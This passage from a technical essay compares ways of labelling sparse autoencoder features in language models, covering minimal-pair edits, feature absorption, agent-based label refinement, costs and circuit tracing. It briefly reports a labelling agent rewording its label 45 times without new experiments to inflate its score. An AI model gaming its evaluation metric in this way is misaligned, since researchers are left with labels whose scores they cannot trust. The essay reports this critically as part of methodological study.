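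Interactions between words are hard to avoid because an SAE sets negative values to zero. Suppose "stop" adds 5 to a feature's input, "won't" adds 4, and the encoder's bias subtracts 6. The two words together give 3, but either one alone gives a negative number, which becomes 0. The activations look like those of a feature that requires both words, even though the encoder just adds their contributions.

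The size of each effect also depends on which frames the researcher picked. If all three frames had ended in "won't" or "don't", the "stop" row would have been high throughout and the interaction would have almost vanished. The averages apply to the language as a whole only as well as the frames represent it.

### Cues that hide each other

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause that the sentence contains twice. The activations here are invented.

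| Text | Activation at "stop" |
|---|---|
| I don't and won't stop | 7.3 |
| I won't stop | 7.2 |
| I don't stop | 7.0 |
| I stop | 0 |

Removing either "don't" or "won't" alone changes almost nothing. A researcher who tried only these two edits would conclude that the contractions don't matter, although the feature needs at least one of them.

Shortening the context from the left avoids the problem in this case. It would remove "I don't and", because "won't stop" is sufficient, and masking "won" in the remaining text would have a large effect. But this method keeps only the nearest cue, so the label might become "stop after won't".

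Masking several tokens at once is a more general solution. With nine tokens before the active one, there are 36 pairs to mask and 512 possible combinations in all, which is few enough to test every one. With 99 tokens before it, there are 4,851 pairs and about 6 × 10^29 combinations.

Redundant cues are also most common in long texts. Bricken and colleagues found features for "the" that were each active in one kind of text, such as mathematics. A page of mathematics is still mathematics after one word changes, so a researcher editing single words would find that only "the" mattered and would choose a label that was far too broad. The same problem arises with sarcasm, legal argument or the language a text is in, because the evidence for each is spread over many words. A short frame, by contrast, may have no room for the context that the feature needs.

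A sentence can also lack two things that the feature needs together. For example, a feature might be inactive on "The dogs had to wait", stay inactive if only "wait" is changed to "stop" or only "had to" to "won't", and activate only when both are changed. Real features can behave like this. Feature 3450 was inactive on every token tried alone but active on some tokens after "Despite". A researcher who starts from a sentence that activates the feature avoids the problem for that trigger, but not for any other trigger the feature may have.

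### Broken sentences and broken words

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, looked for features that represent 18 linguistic phenomena, such as plural nouns and similes, in Llama 3.1 8B. For plurals, they paired "I like these books" with "I like these book". A feature that is active only on the first sentence may respond to the plural or to correct grammar.

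Minimal pairs often came out ungrammatical, so a second set of controls used grammatical sentences, such as "I like this book". This sentence changes two words instead of one, so a feature could be responding to "these". Neither control rules out every alternative explanation, but a feature that passes both has fewer of them.

For the 13 phenomena with both kinds of control, the two sets mostly gave similar results. The largest gap was for metaphor, where removing the metaphor deactivated the chosen feature every time in the minimal pairs and 89% of the time in the correct sentences. The similarity is less reassuring than it seems, because Jing and colleagues chose features partly for being almost inactive on both sets of controls.

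A vocabulary scan of one slot can also miss features for words that span several tokens. Gemma 3 divides "limestone" into "lim" and "estone", and the scan tests each piece by itself but never the whole word, so a feature for types of rock could stay at zero on both pieces. Substitution can leave out some of the best test words if replacements must have the same number of tokens as the original.

### Concepts with gaps

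Even with a natural sentence and a clean swap, the replacement may be an exception to the feature's usual behaviour. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in layer 3 looks like a feature for words that start with S. It identified such words with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. In one prompt containing a series of S-words, it was active on all of them except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active there instead.

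This is feature absorption, as with the mathematics and algebra features, and the sparsity penalty produces it. The word "short" always starts with S, so without absorption two features would be active on it, one for the letter and one for the word. If their decoder directions are at right angles and have length 1, and rebuilding the hidden state takes an activation of 1 from each, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions can rebuild the same hidden state with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. This lowers the loss without worsening the reconstruction, so training favours a "short" feature that also represents the letter S and an S feature that is inactive on "short".

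Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general concept was inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

They also checked that the information about the first letter had moved to feature 1085. Removing that feature's contribution on "short" had by far the largest effect on Gemma's ability to name the first letter. After they took out the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

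Suppose a researcher finds feature 6510 active on "small", then tries "short" in the same slot and sees the activation fall to zero. Since both words start with S and describe size, the researcher might drop the correct idea about spelling and look for a difference in meaning. "Starts with S" is wrong about "short" as a description of where the feature is active, but abandoning the label because of one exception would lose most of what there is to know about the feature.

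Trying more words in the same frame would help here, because it would show that "short" doesn't activate the feature while hundreds of other S-words do. Trying the same two words in more frames wouldn't show this, and the top-activating examples can't. The single-prompt method therefore has an advantage in this case if the researcher tries enough tokens.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in sparser ones. They counted a case only if the main features for a letter were completely inactive and one other feature clearly represented the letter in their place, so they probably undercounted. Their evidence comes from spelling, where the right answer is always known. It is harder to measure how often absorption leaves gaps in features for less definite concepts.

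### What a synonym changes

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much an ordinary edit changes which features are active on a text. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each input, each with one token replaced by a synonym. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each version and read the features at the end, some distance from the edit. They calculated the share of the most active features that stayed among the most active.

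Across five SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, that share was between 66% and 73%, so one synonym replaced about 30% of the set. Some turnover is reasonable, since a synonym differs in spelling and often slightly in meaning. But when a researcher edits one sentence and sees a feature switch off, many other features have probably switched off too, for reasons that may have little to do with the intended change.

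The strongest features changed much less. Li and colleagues also tracked the five features with the highest activations on each input, and replacing a word with a synonym never switched any of them off. The turnover must therefore come from features below the top five. Synonyms never switched on any of the five features with the lowest activations either, but many of those probably never activate on any input. Replacements chosen to be as disruptive as possible, however, often switched off even strongly active features.

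This suggests starting from a sentence that strongly activates the feature, because an irrelevant edit is then unlikely to deactivate it. When the activation starts out weak, a drop to zero is poor evidence about what the feature responds to.

### The same words in different frames

An independent researcher tested the effect of frames more directly on Gemma 3 270M, a small model, using an SAE with about 16,000 features. The test used ten abstract words or phrases, such as "censorship" and "immigration policy", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano". In an earlier experiment, the two kinds had activated almost entirely different features.

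That experiment had a flaw. It put the abstract words into "A nuance of the debate over ___ is" and the concrete ones into "One of the components of ___ is". A feature for debates would have looked like a feature for abstract words. The new test therefore put all 20 into shared frames, such as "Tell me about ___" and "The concept of ___", and measured the overlap between the two sets of active features:

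$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\#\{\text{features active on both kinds of word}\}}{\#\{\text{features active on either kind}\}}$$

| Text given to the model | Overlap |
|---|---|
| A different frame for each kind of word | 0.06 |
| Four shared frames | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The word or phrase alone | 0.15 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | 0.33 |

The unequal frames had exaggerated the difference between abstract and concrete words without creating it. (The Wikipedia figure isn't strictly comparable, because the researcher read the features at the word itself there and at the end of the prompt elsewhere.)

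Individual features were far less consistent than the overall pattern. For each feature, the researcher compared its preference for one kind of word when the words stood alone with its preference in full prompts. The correlation was 0.211, so a feature's preference on bare words accounts for about 4% of the variance in its preference in prompts. This matters for vocabulary scans because the default frame in Liu and colleagues' system presents each token almost alone.

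Some features kept their preference across frames. In at least four of the five frames, 57 features responded more to the concrete words, and 33 of them did so in all five. Only 18 features responded more to the abstract words in at least four frames, and 4 of them did so in all five. If this holds more widely, testing with one sentence is more reliable for a feature for rocks or blood than for one for policy or justice. The test used ten words of each kind and one small model, so the contrast is only suggestive.

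More frames also couldn't correct a poorly chosen word list. About 30% of the steady features for concrete words seemed to be coincidences. One apparently responds to the letter m, which appears in "limestone", "atmosphere" and several other words on the concrete list. That feature passed the frame test because every frame used the same words.

### Repeating the edit

The natural remedy is to make the same edit in many sentences. If $s_j^{+}$ is a sentence with the property of interest and $s_j^{-}$ is the same sentence without it, the average effect over $N$ pairs is

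$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[a(s_j^{+}) - a(s_j^{-})\big]$$

The average estimates the token effect, and the spread of the individual differences shows the interaction. Both are necessary. In the table of dogs, replacing "wait" with "stop" makes a difference of 9, 0 and 0 in the three frames, so the average of 3 doesn't match the effect in any of them.

In *LinguaLens* (2025), a later version of their study, Jing and colleagues took 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, and wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each. The edit between the two sentences in a pair had to change the smallest unit that carries the phenomenon and keep the sentence's meaning. Removing the passive voice, for instance, would change "is eaten" to "eats".

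They ranked features by two probabilities as well as by the average effect. A feature counts as on if its activation reaches its median over the whole set of sentences. Among pairs where the feature is off without the phenomenon, the *probability of sufficiency* is the share in which adding the phenomenon turns it on. Among pairs where the feature is on with the phenomenon, the *probability of necessity* is the share in which removing the phenomenon turns it off.

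Suppose that, across 50 pairs of sentences with and without the phenomenon, a feature is on only with the phenomenon in 40 pairs, on in both sentences in 8, and off in both in 2. Its probability of sufficiency is 40/42, or 0.95, and its probability of necessity is 40/48, or 0.83. The feature almost always turns on when the phenomenon appears, but something else can activate it too. An average effect would combine these two facts into one number.

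For the features that Jing and colleagues selected, the average probability of sufficiency ranged from 0.61 for Chinese word forms to 0.84 for Chinese syntax, and necessity ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. So even the best features they found for a phenomenon missed it in a good share of sentences. The figures may be lower on new sentences, because Jing and colleagues tested the features on the same sentences they had used to choose them. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) avoids this problem by setting aside 20% of its minimal pairs for testing. The pairs come from BLiMP, an existing collection in which one sentence of each pair follows a rule of grammar and the other breaks it.

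Even an average over many pairs can't show that a feature responds to the intended property rather than to any similar change. Showing this requires a *control edit*, which changes something comparable in the same sentence but leaves the property alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) includes one in a set of prompts about subjects and verbs. In the invented sentences below, the feature's activation is read at "clearly", the same token in every row.

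| Text | Edit | Expected from "plural subject" | Expected from "plural noun nearby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key by the cabinet clearly | none | inactive | inactive |
| The keys by the cabinet clearly | subject | active | active |
| The key by the cabinets clearly | control | inactive | active |

Without the third row, the predictions from the two labels are the same. Delisle and Tan combined ten sentence templates with 40 subject words and 20 distractors, which have the same role as "cabinet" here. They used each noun in the singular and the plural, which gives $10 \times 40 \times 2 \times 20 \times 2 = 32{,}000$ prompts. They kept only examples in which the sentences had the same number of tokens and the matching words were in the same positions. They also selected features and tested them on different templates and words, so a feature tied to one template or one noun would fail the test.

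Their experiment changed activations inside the model to see whether it would switch between "is" and "are", so it didn't test labels. But anyone labelling features could use the same design. A feature for plural subjects should respond to the subject edit in most templates and to the control edit in almost none.

### What the repetition costs

The number of sentence frames needed depends on how rare an exception the researcher wants to catch. If an edit lacks its usual effect in one frame out of ten, the chance that none of $N$ randomly chosen frames shows the exception is $0.9^N$. It takes 22 frames to bring that chance below 10%, or 230 if the exception occurs in one frame out of a hundred.

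Testing 230 frames, each with one original, one edit and one control, takes 690 runs, which is still very little compute. Scanning Gemma 2's whole vocabulary in 50 frames takes far more, about 12.8 million runs.

Writing the sentences is usually the larger part of the work. Jing and colleagues needed 14,500 of them for 145 phenomena. A researcher can use the same set to test every feature in an SAE, but can only find properties that somebody thought to include. A fixed set of pairs allows much less freedom than the single-prompt method, which let a researcher start from one sentence that activated the feature and see what mattered.

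At this stage, the label is based on what many texts have in common, so the procedure is a multi-prompt method with a controlled edit inside each prompt. The choice of frames then matters in the same way as the choice of corpus. Fifty frames from novels could lead to a different label than fifty questions from Quora. Frames that look similar to a reader may also affect the model differently, since Tian and colleagues found features that did not activate on close imitations of their own activating examples.

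The best passages to edit are probably short excerpts of real text from a varied corpus. Some should be excerpts on which the feature is inactive, because editing them may reveal something else that activates it.

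## Which method gives better labels, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two methods. They had one agent, the large language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write, test and revise labels for the same 100 features in two runs. The features came from published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The agent started one run from Neuronpedia's activating passages and the other from a vocabulary scan in which each token appeared almost alone in its text.

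### Scores for the same 100 features

To test a label, the agent writes some prompts that fit it and some near misses that fall just outside it, an idea taken from Ma and colleagues. It then measures the feature's real activations on both. Activation coverage, $A$, is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection, $B$, is the share of near misses that don't. The *Input score* is their harmonic mean:

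$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers than to the higher. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0.5, the score is 0.67, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary average.

The label "the word stop" is too broad for the "stop" feature. It would lose points on activation coverage because "Meet me at the bus stop" fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow and would lose points on boundary rejection, because the near miss "They won't stop" activates the feature.

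| Starting evidence | Stage | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | First label | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| Corpus passages | After refinement | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Vocabulary scan | First label | 68.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| Vocabulary scan | After refinement | 84.8% | 92.6% | 88.5% |

The first labels give the cleaner comparison, because refinement puts both sets through the same kind of written test. Before refinement, labels from corpus passages led by 9.4 points. Refinement cut the lead to 2.9 points.

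The remaining lead is entirely in activation coverage, so labels that started from a scan were still more often too broad. One likely reason is that scanning isolated tokens doesn't show which contexts a feature needs to activate.

The published averages are consistent with five prompts of each kind per feature. If that is right, the final gap in activation coverage is 34 prompts out of 500, and the gap in boundary rejection is only 7, which could easily be chance. The agent also recalculates the cut-off for "active" for each label, so two labels for the same feature may not be tested in quite the same way.

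### How the agent revises a label

The agent accepts a label if both components reach 0.8. Otherwise it checks which one failed, revises the label, and tests it again on new prompts, for up to ten rounds. It also describes what the feature does to the model's output, and uses some of the rounds to fix that description. In a larger run on 250 features, it used an average of 2.92 rounds.

When activation coverage is low, the agent narrows the label to the pattern it has observed. This worked well for feature 6750 in layer 18. The first label mixed words for adding with words like "extra" and "supplementary". After five rounds, the label covered only the idea of adding, as in "added", "append" and "bolt on", in several languages. The final Input score was 1.

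When boundary rejection is low, the agent adds exclusions to the label and writes harder near misses. This repair is harder to defend. If near misses activate the feature, the label is too narrow, and the natural remedy is to widen it. Suppose the label for the "stop" feature is "stop after don't", and "They won't stop" activates the feature. The agent could add "but not after can't" and write its next near misses with "can't". None of these would activate the feature, so the score would rise, although the label would still leave out "won't".

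The agent also returns the label from its best round, as judged by the same scores it was optimizing. Each test uses five prompts, so a label can score well by chance. If a feature is active on 80% of the texts that fit a label, it has a 33% chance of activating on all five prompts in one round and a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three independent rounds. Some of the gain from refinement may therefore come from repeating the test.

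Liu and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two human raters to check the scores for the feature's effect on the output and its relation to the input, but not the Input score. For the Input score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both the labels and the test prompts, so a misreading of a label could carry over from one to the other. The activations come straight from Gemma and the SAE, so they don't depend on any model's judgement. Testing the final labels on new prompts written by a different model would remove much of the doubt.

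Refinement seems to have helped most in deep layers. In the run on 250 features, the first labels had an average boundary rejection of 0.94 in layer 0 and 0.74 in layer 24. After refinement, the averages were 0.96 and 0.94.

Scores were lower on SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The average Input score was 75.3%, or 80.5% when the agent could use notes it had saved while working on Gemma. In layer 7, the feature was active on only 57% of the fitting prompts even with those notes. The 91.4% for Gemma is therefore a poor guide to how well the same agent would do on a new model.

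### The cost of collecting evidence

Liu and colleagues measure how much text Gemma processes to gather the evidence, counted in token positions. Neuronpedia's corpus pass used 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 4,718,592 positions. It gave passages for every feature in all five layers that Liu and colleagues studied.

At two tokens per text, the default vocabulary scan comes to 511,988 positions, and it also covers every feature. The extra cost comes from follow-up scans, which the agent requested for one feature at a time. Over the 100 features, these came to 8,274,156 positions, an average of about 82,742 per feature. The expected cost of labelling $n$ features is then

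$$C(n) = 511{,}988 + 82{,}742\,n$$

| Features labelled | Corpus pass | Scan with average follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.72 million | 0.59 million |
| 50 | 4.72 million | 4.65 million |
| 51 | 4.72 million | 4.73 million |
| 100 | 4.72 million | 8.79 million |

For one feature, scanning uses 87.4% fewer positions than the corpus pass, and for 100 features it uses 86.2% more. The break-even point is just under 51 features. (The figures for 1 and 100 features come from Liu and colleagues. The break-even point is arithmetic from their averages, not something they measured.)

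The average of 82,742 positions per feature comes from a very uneven distribution. The five features that triggered follow-up scans averaged about 1.65 million positions each, and the other 95 needed no follow-up. A batch with two such features would still use fewer positions than the corpus pass, but a batch with three would use more. If no feature needed follow-up, the scan would use fewer positions than the corpus pass however large the batch was.

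All five were in layer 18. If 20 of the 100 features came from that layer, a researcher working only on layer 18 would break even at about ten features. This sample gives no break-even point for the other four layers.

Position counts are also only a rough measure of compute, and they leave out the labelling model's input and output. Liu and colleagues' agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature when it started from corpus passages. For 100 features, that is 75.8 million tokens through a model far larger than Gemma 2 2B, compared with fewer than 9 million positions through Gemma for either kind of evidence. The choice between a corpus and a scan therefore makes little difference to total compute, which depends much more on the number of rounds of testing.

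In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, writing a single-pass label and testing it by detection takes a little over 18,000 tokens per feature. That is about one fortieth of what the agent used, though part of the agent's total went to describing the feature's output. If an SAE is already on Neuronpedia, a new user does not need to run the corpus pass.

### Hypotheses from top passages, tests on new sentences

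Many recent systems combine the methods. One example is SAGE, by Han and colleagues, which uses GPT-5 for every step. GPT-5 first writes several hypotheses based on the top passages, and at least one should be about what does *not* activate the feature.

For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a sentence that should activate the feature strongly and measures the activation. Suppose one hypothesis for the "stop" feature is "stop after a negative contraction", and the test sentence is "I can't stop laughing". The activation is zero. GPT-5 then has four options:

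- *Accept* the hypothesis, if the activations match its predictions.
- *Reject* it, if repeated tests fail.
- *Refine* it, if the results match in part. Here the new version might be "stop after don't or won't".
- *Refute* the prediction, which means keeping the hypothesis for now and writing another sentence to find out why the test failed.

The loop continues until the system has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or runs out of turns. A final review checks whether each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests and can trigger more. The accepted hypotheses become the label, which may list several meanings.

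Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. *Generative accuracy* is the share of new texts, written from the label alone, on which the feature's activation exceeds half its highest value in the top passages. *Predictive accuracy* is a simulation score like the one Bills and colleagues used, calculated on held-out corpus passages. The figures below are averages over the four layers.

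| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE raised generative accuracy by 0.23 to 0.33 but predictive accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.13. The test for generative accuracy closely resembles SAGE's own loop, in which GPT-5 writes a sentence from a hypothesis and checks the activation. Predictive accuracy is tested on ordinary text, which the loop doesn't use after its first step. Even SAGE's generative scores were sometimes low. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, its labels produced activating text only 28% of the time, compared with 9% for Neuronpedia's.

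Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on their 100 Gemma features and report an Input score of 78.3% for SAGE and 91.4% for their own agent. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens per feature, 796,000 for SAGE and 758,000 for the agent. Most of the gap in scores is in boundary rejection, where SAGE scored 72.8% and the agent 91.2%. SAGE's labels were therefore more often too narrow, which fits its tendency to tie a feature to an exact string, such as the "'t" in "can't".

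But the comparison favours the agent that optimises the Input score directly. Its first labels, written before any refinement, scored 82.1%, higher than SAGE's labels after a full round of experiments. It seems unlikely that reading the passages once is better than reading them and then testing hypotheses, so the difference probably has a lot to do with how each system words its labels and which model it uses.

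Liu and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 25 features. With no limit on spending, it reached an Input score of 94.0%, but it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, over 17 times as many as their own agent. If the two sets of features are comparable, the extra tokens improved the Input score very little.

Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) have aims closer to SAGE's in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*. They suspected that some features seem impossible to interpret only because researchers ask for a label in one attempt. Their agents form hypotheses, test them on new sequences, and revise the labels based on the activations. On hard-to-interpret features, they report 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to them turned out to activate on tokens that express conceptual parallelism.

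The 7.7% gain is modest, but it comes from features that are hard to label, where a new method can help most. Top passages alone are often enough to label a feature that responds to one word, so an average over all features could hide a real benefit for the hard ones. For the same reason, the gain across a whole SAE would probably be smaller.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested each hypothesis on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. They ranked the labels on seven measures and revised them up to four times. One feature's first label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the text was informal French.

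A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the labelling model, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker support for testing than they look, because after four revisions the ranking includes four new labels and only one original. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. Revised labels often resemble each other, so the right figure for chance may be lower. A fairer test would compare the original with a single revised label, chosen in advance.

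### When more testing doesn't raise the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, expected an agent to improve on Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found fault with 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input of features better explained by their effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

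Their agent could write sentences that should activate a feature, sentences that shouldn't, and matched pairs that differed only in the property under test. It could also try to disprove its own hypothesis with difficult cases. They then scored the agent's labels, Delphi's labels and human experts' labels on 27 features. The experts could read passages that activated a feature, test their own prompts, and change the feature's activation to see the effect on the output.

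| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent did no better than single-pass labelling, and the experts did much worse than both. For example, one feature is active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". An expert's label covered all three phrases and named the active word in each, but it scored only 59% on detection. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

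Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better and that the scoring penalised them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the scorer, may have applied labels with several conditions poorly, whereas a short label that covers the most common case is easy to apply. This is plausible for the "so far" feature but less convincing for all 27 features, because the people who judged the experts' labels better also set the criteria those labels were written to meet.

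The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its label 45 times without running any more experiments, for a gain of about two percentage points. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. Liu and colleagues' agent could also raise its scores through rewording alone, since it revises labels to improve the scores that decide which one it returns.

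Some features may have no short label that would score well. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 27 features by how much of their total activation fell on a single token. The best available label, whoever wrote it, averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most spread out. Five features per group is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Foote and colleagues' finding that token graphs worked much better in layers where neurons depended on little context.

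Much of the difference between these results and the large gains from SAGE and from Liu and colleagues' agent comes from the type of test. Systems that revise labels using sentences written for the purpose gain most when the labels are tested on other such sentences. Detection and fuzzing test labels on corpus passages, which Delphi also uses to write its labels. A fair comparison would score every label on both kinds of text.

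It still wouldn't show which label is correct, because nobody has a list of correct labels to compare with. Researchers could partly solve this problem by using features whose labels a computer can check, such as Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script. They could label a few dozen of these by each method and see which method's labels come closer to the known rules. The results might not carry over to abstract features, which have no such rules.

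The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling all 16,384 features of one small SAE would cost about $6,400 to $27,900. Writing and scoring the same number of single-pass labels with Llama 70B would cost around $100, by Paulo and colleagues' estimates. The comparison involves different models and prices, but the gap is large enough that it makes sense to label every feature from corpus passages first and run the experiments only on features that matter to a particular study.

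### Using general labels to read one prompt

Researchers do something similar in *circuit tracing*, where they use labels drawn from many prompts to explain how a model processes one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which relies on features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and later ones.

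An *attribution graph* covers one chosen prompt. Its nodes include the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another on the way to the predicted token. Even without its less important parts, a graph can have hundreds of nodes, so a reader needs labels to follow it.

Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features by hand, using corpus passages, the tokens each feature promotes, and its neighbours in the graph. They sometimes started from automated labels but found human ones more reliable. Parkhamchuk and Payne's scores suggest the opposite, though the purpose was different. A label in a graph has to help a person understand one computation, whether or not a language model can use it to sort passages. Ameisen and colleagues add that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs.

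One prompt asked the model to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and it correctly added "DAG" after the "N". Three features were active on "Digital", and each responded to the word in different cases and contexts. Someone reading corpus passages could reasonably label all three "the word digital". That label would be accurate, but it wouldn't name the only property of the word that mattered in this prompt, which was that it starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three features because they had positive links to the same later features.

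A general label can also look obviously wrong on a particular prompt. When the model completed a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one of the active features was one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based on its top passages would probably have mentioned only "synergy", and a reader who saw that label on "Jordan" would know that it was incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues kept the feature in the group for Michael Jordan because it shared the relevant property on this prompt.

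This helps catch poor labels because the prompt provides a test that the labeller did not choose, but it works only when the mismatch is obvious. If the label had been "famous athletes", nobody would have questioned it, even if the feature responded to something else associated with Jordan. A labeller may also choose whichever property gives the most appealing explanation. To guard against this, the researchers changed the activations of whole groups of features inside the model and checked the effects. When they suppressed the group for "Digital" or the one for "Analytics", the features that promote "DA" became weaker, as expected from the graph.

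Hand-labelling takes time, and two projects have tried to automate the grouping in opposite ways. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives the features' descriptions to a language model and asks it to sort them into groups. The test used questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state that contains a city before naming the state's capital. The method recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts, so general labels were good enough for this task.

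By contrast, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of prompts about chosen concepts. The paper's reason is that labels from corpus activations are often not checked by causal intervention. Such prompts could separate the properties of "Digital" that a corpus label combines, for instance by using other words that start with D, but only if someone first thinks of the right concept to test.

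For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues used a scan as well as corpus passages. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=", and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign for all two-digit additions. This scan varies two slots in one frame, which is practical because it takes only 10,000 prompts if each number runs from 0 to 99.

The plots showed patterns that would be hard to spot in a list of passages. A diagonal stripe meant a feature depended on the sum, and a grid meant it depended on the final digits. Some features were active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, a combination the model uses to work out the last digit of the answer.

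The form of the features also ruled out some labels in advance. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly adds a contribution from each. Writing $g(x,y)$ for that total,

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

If the threshold is zero and the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. The feature is then also active on 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5. "The sum is 5" therefore can't be an exact label for such a feature, and the model needs an intermediate step to compute a feature that the label fits exactly.

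In this sentence frame, the plots show completely how the features respond to the two numbers, which no set of top passages could do. The plots don't cover dates, prices or page numbers, which may also activate the same features, so the researchers used them alongside the corpus passages.

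## What neither method shows about a feature's role

The label "Stop after don't or won't" describes where the invented "stop" feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output. The feature might make "crying" or "laughing" more likely as the next word, help a later layer detect a complaint, or have no effect on the output. Neither reading many prompts nor changing one sentence can settle this, because both methods measure only the feature's activation.

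A feature's encoder direction determines what triggers it and its decoder direction determines its effect, so the two can differ. Two features with the same encoder weights but different decoder directions would activate identically on every text, so either method would give them the same label, even if one promoted "crying" and the other "now".

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to intervene on it. *Steering* means setting the feature's activation to a chosen value, usually a high one, while the model runs. *Ablation* means setting it to zero. If the feature has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, setting the activation to $c$ changes the hidden state $h$ to

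$$h' = h + (c - a_i)\,d_i$$

For ablation, $c$ is 0. Some experiments replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction before making the change. The measured effect then includes the loss of whatever the reconstruction left out, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out.

Even a clean intervention can be misleading about a feature's role. The same survey describes an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit. So a feature can be useful for steering even if the model doesn't normally use it to reach its answer.

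### Labels based on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", a role nobody could infer from the business sentences alone.

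They compared three kinds of evidence for writing a label. *MaxAct* is the multi-prompt method, with most weight on the top-activating examples.

*VocabProj* uses no prompts. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a *logit*, or raw score, for each possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, as it does in the model before this step. The explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

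*TokenChange* runs 32 random passages through the model, first normally and then with the feature's activation fixed at a chosen value. It averages the change in each token's logit and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits rose or fell the most. Despite its name, TokenChange differs from the single-prompt method, which changes tokens in the input and measures the feature's activation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is so lenient that "the word stop" would probably pass for the "stop" feature, because one sentence with "won't stop" is enough to raise the average above zero.

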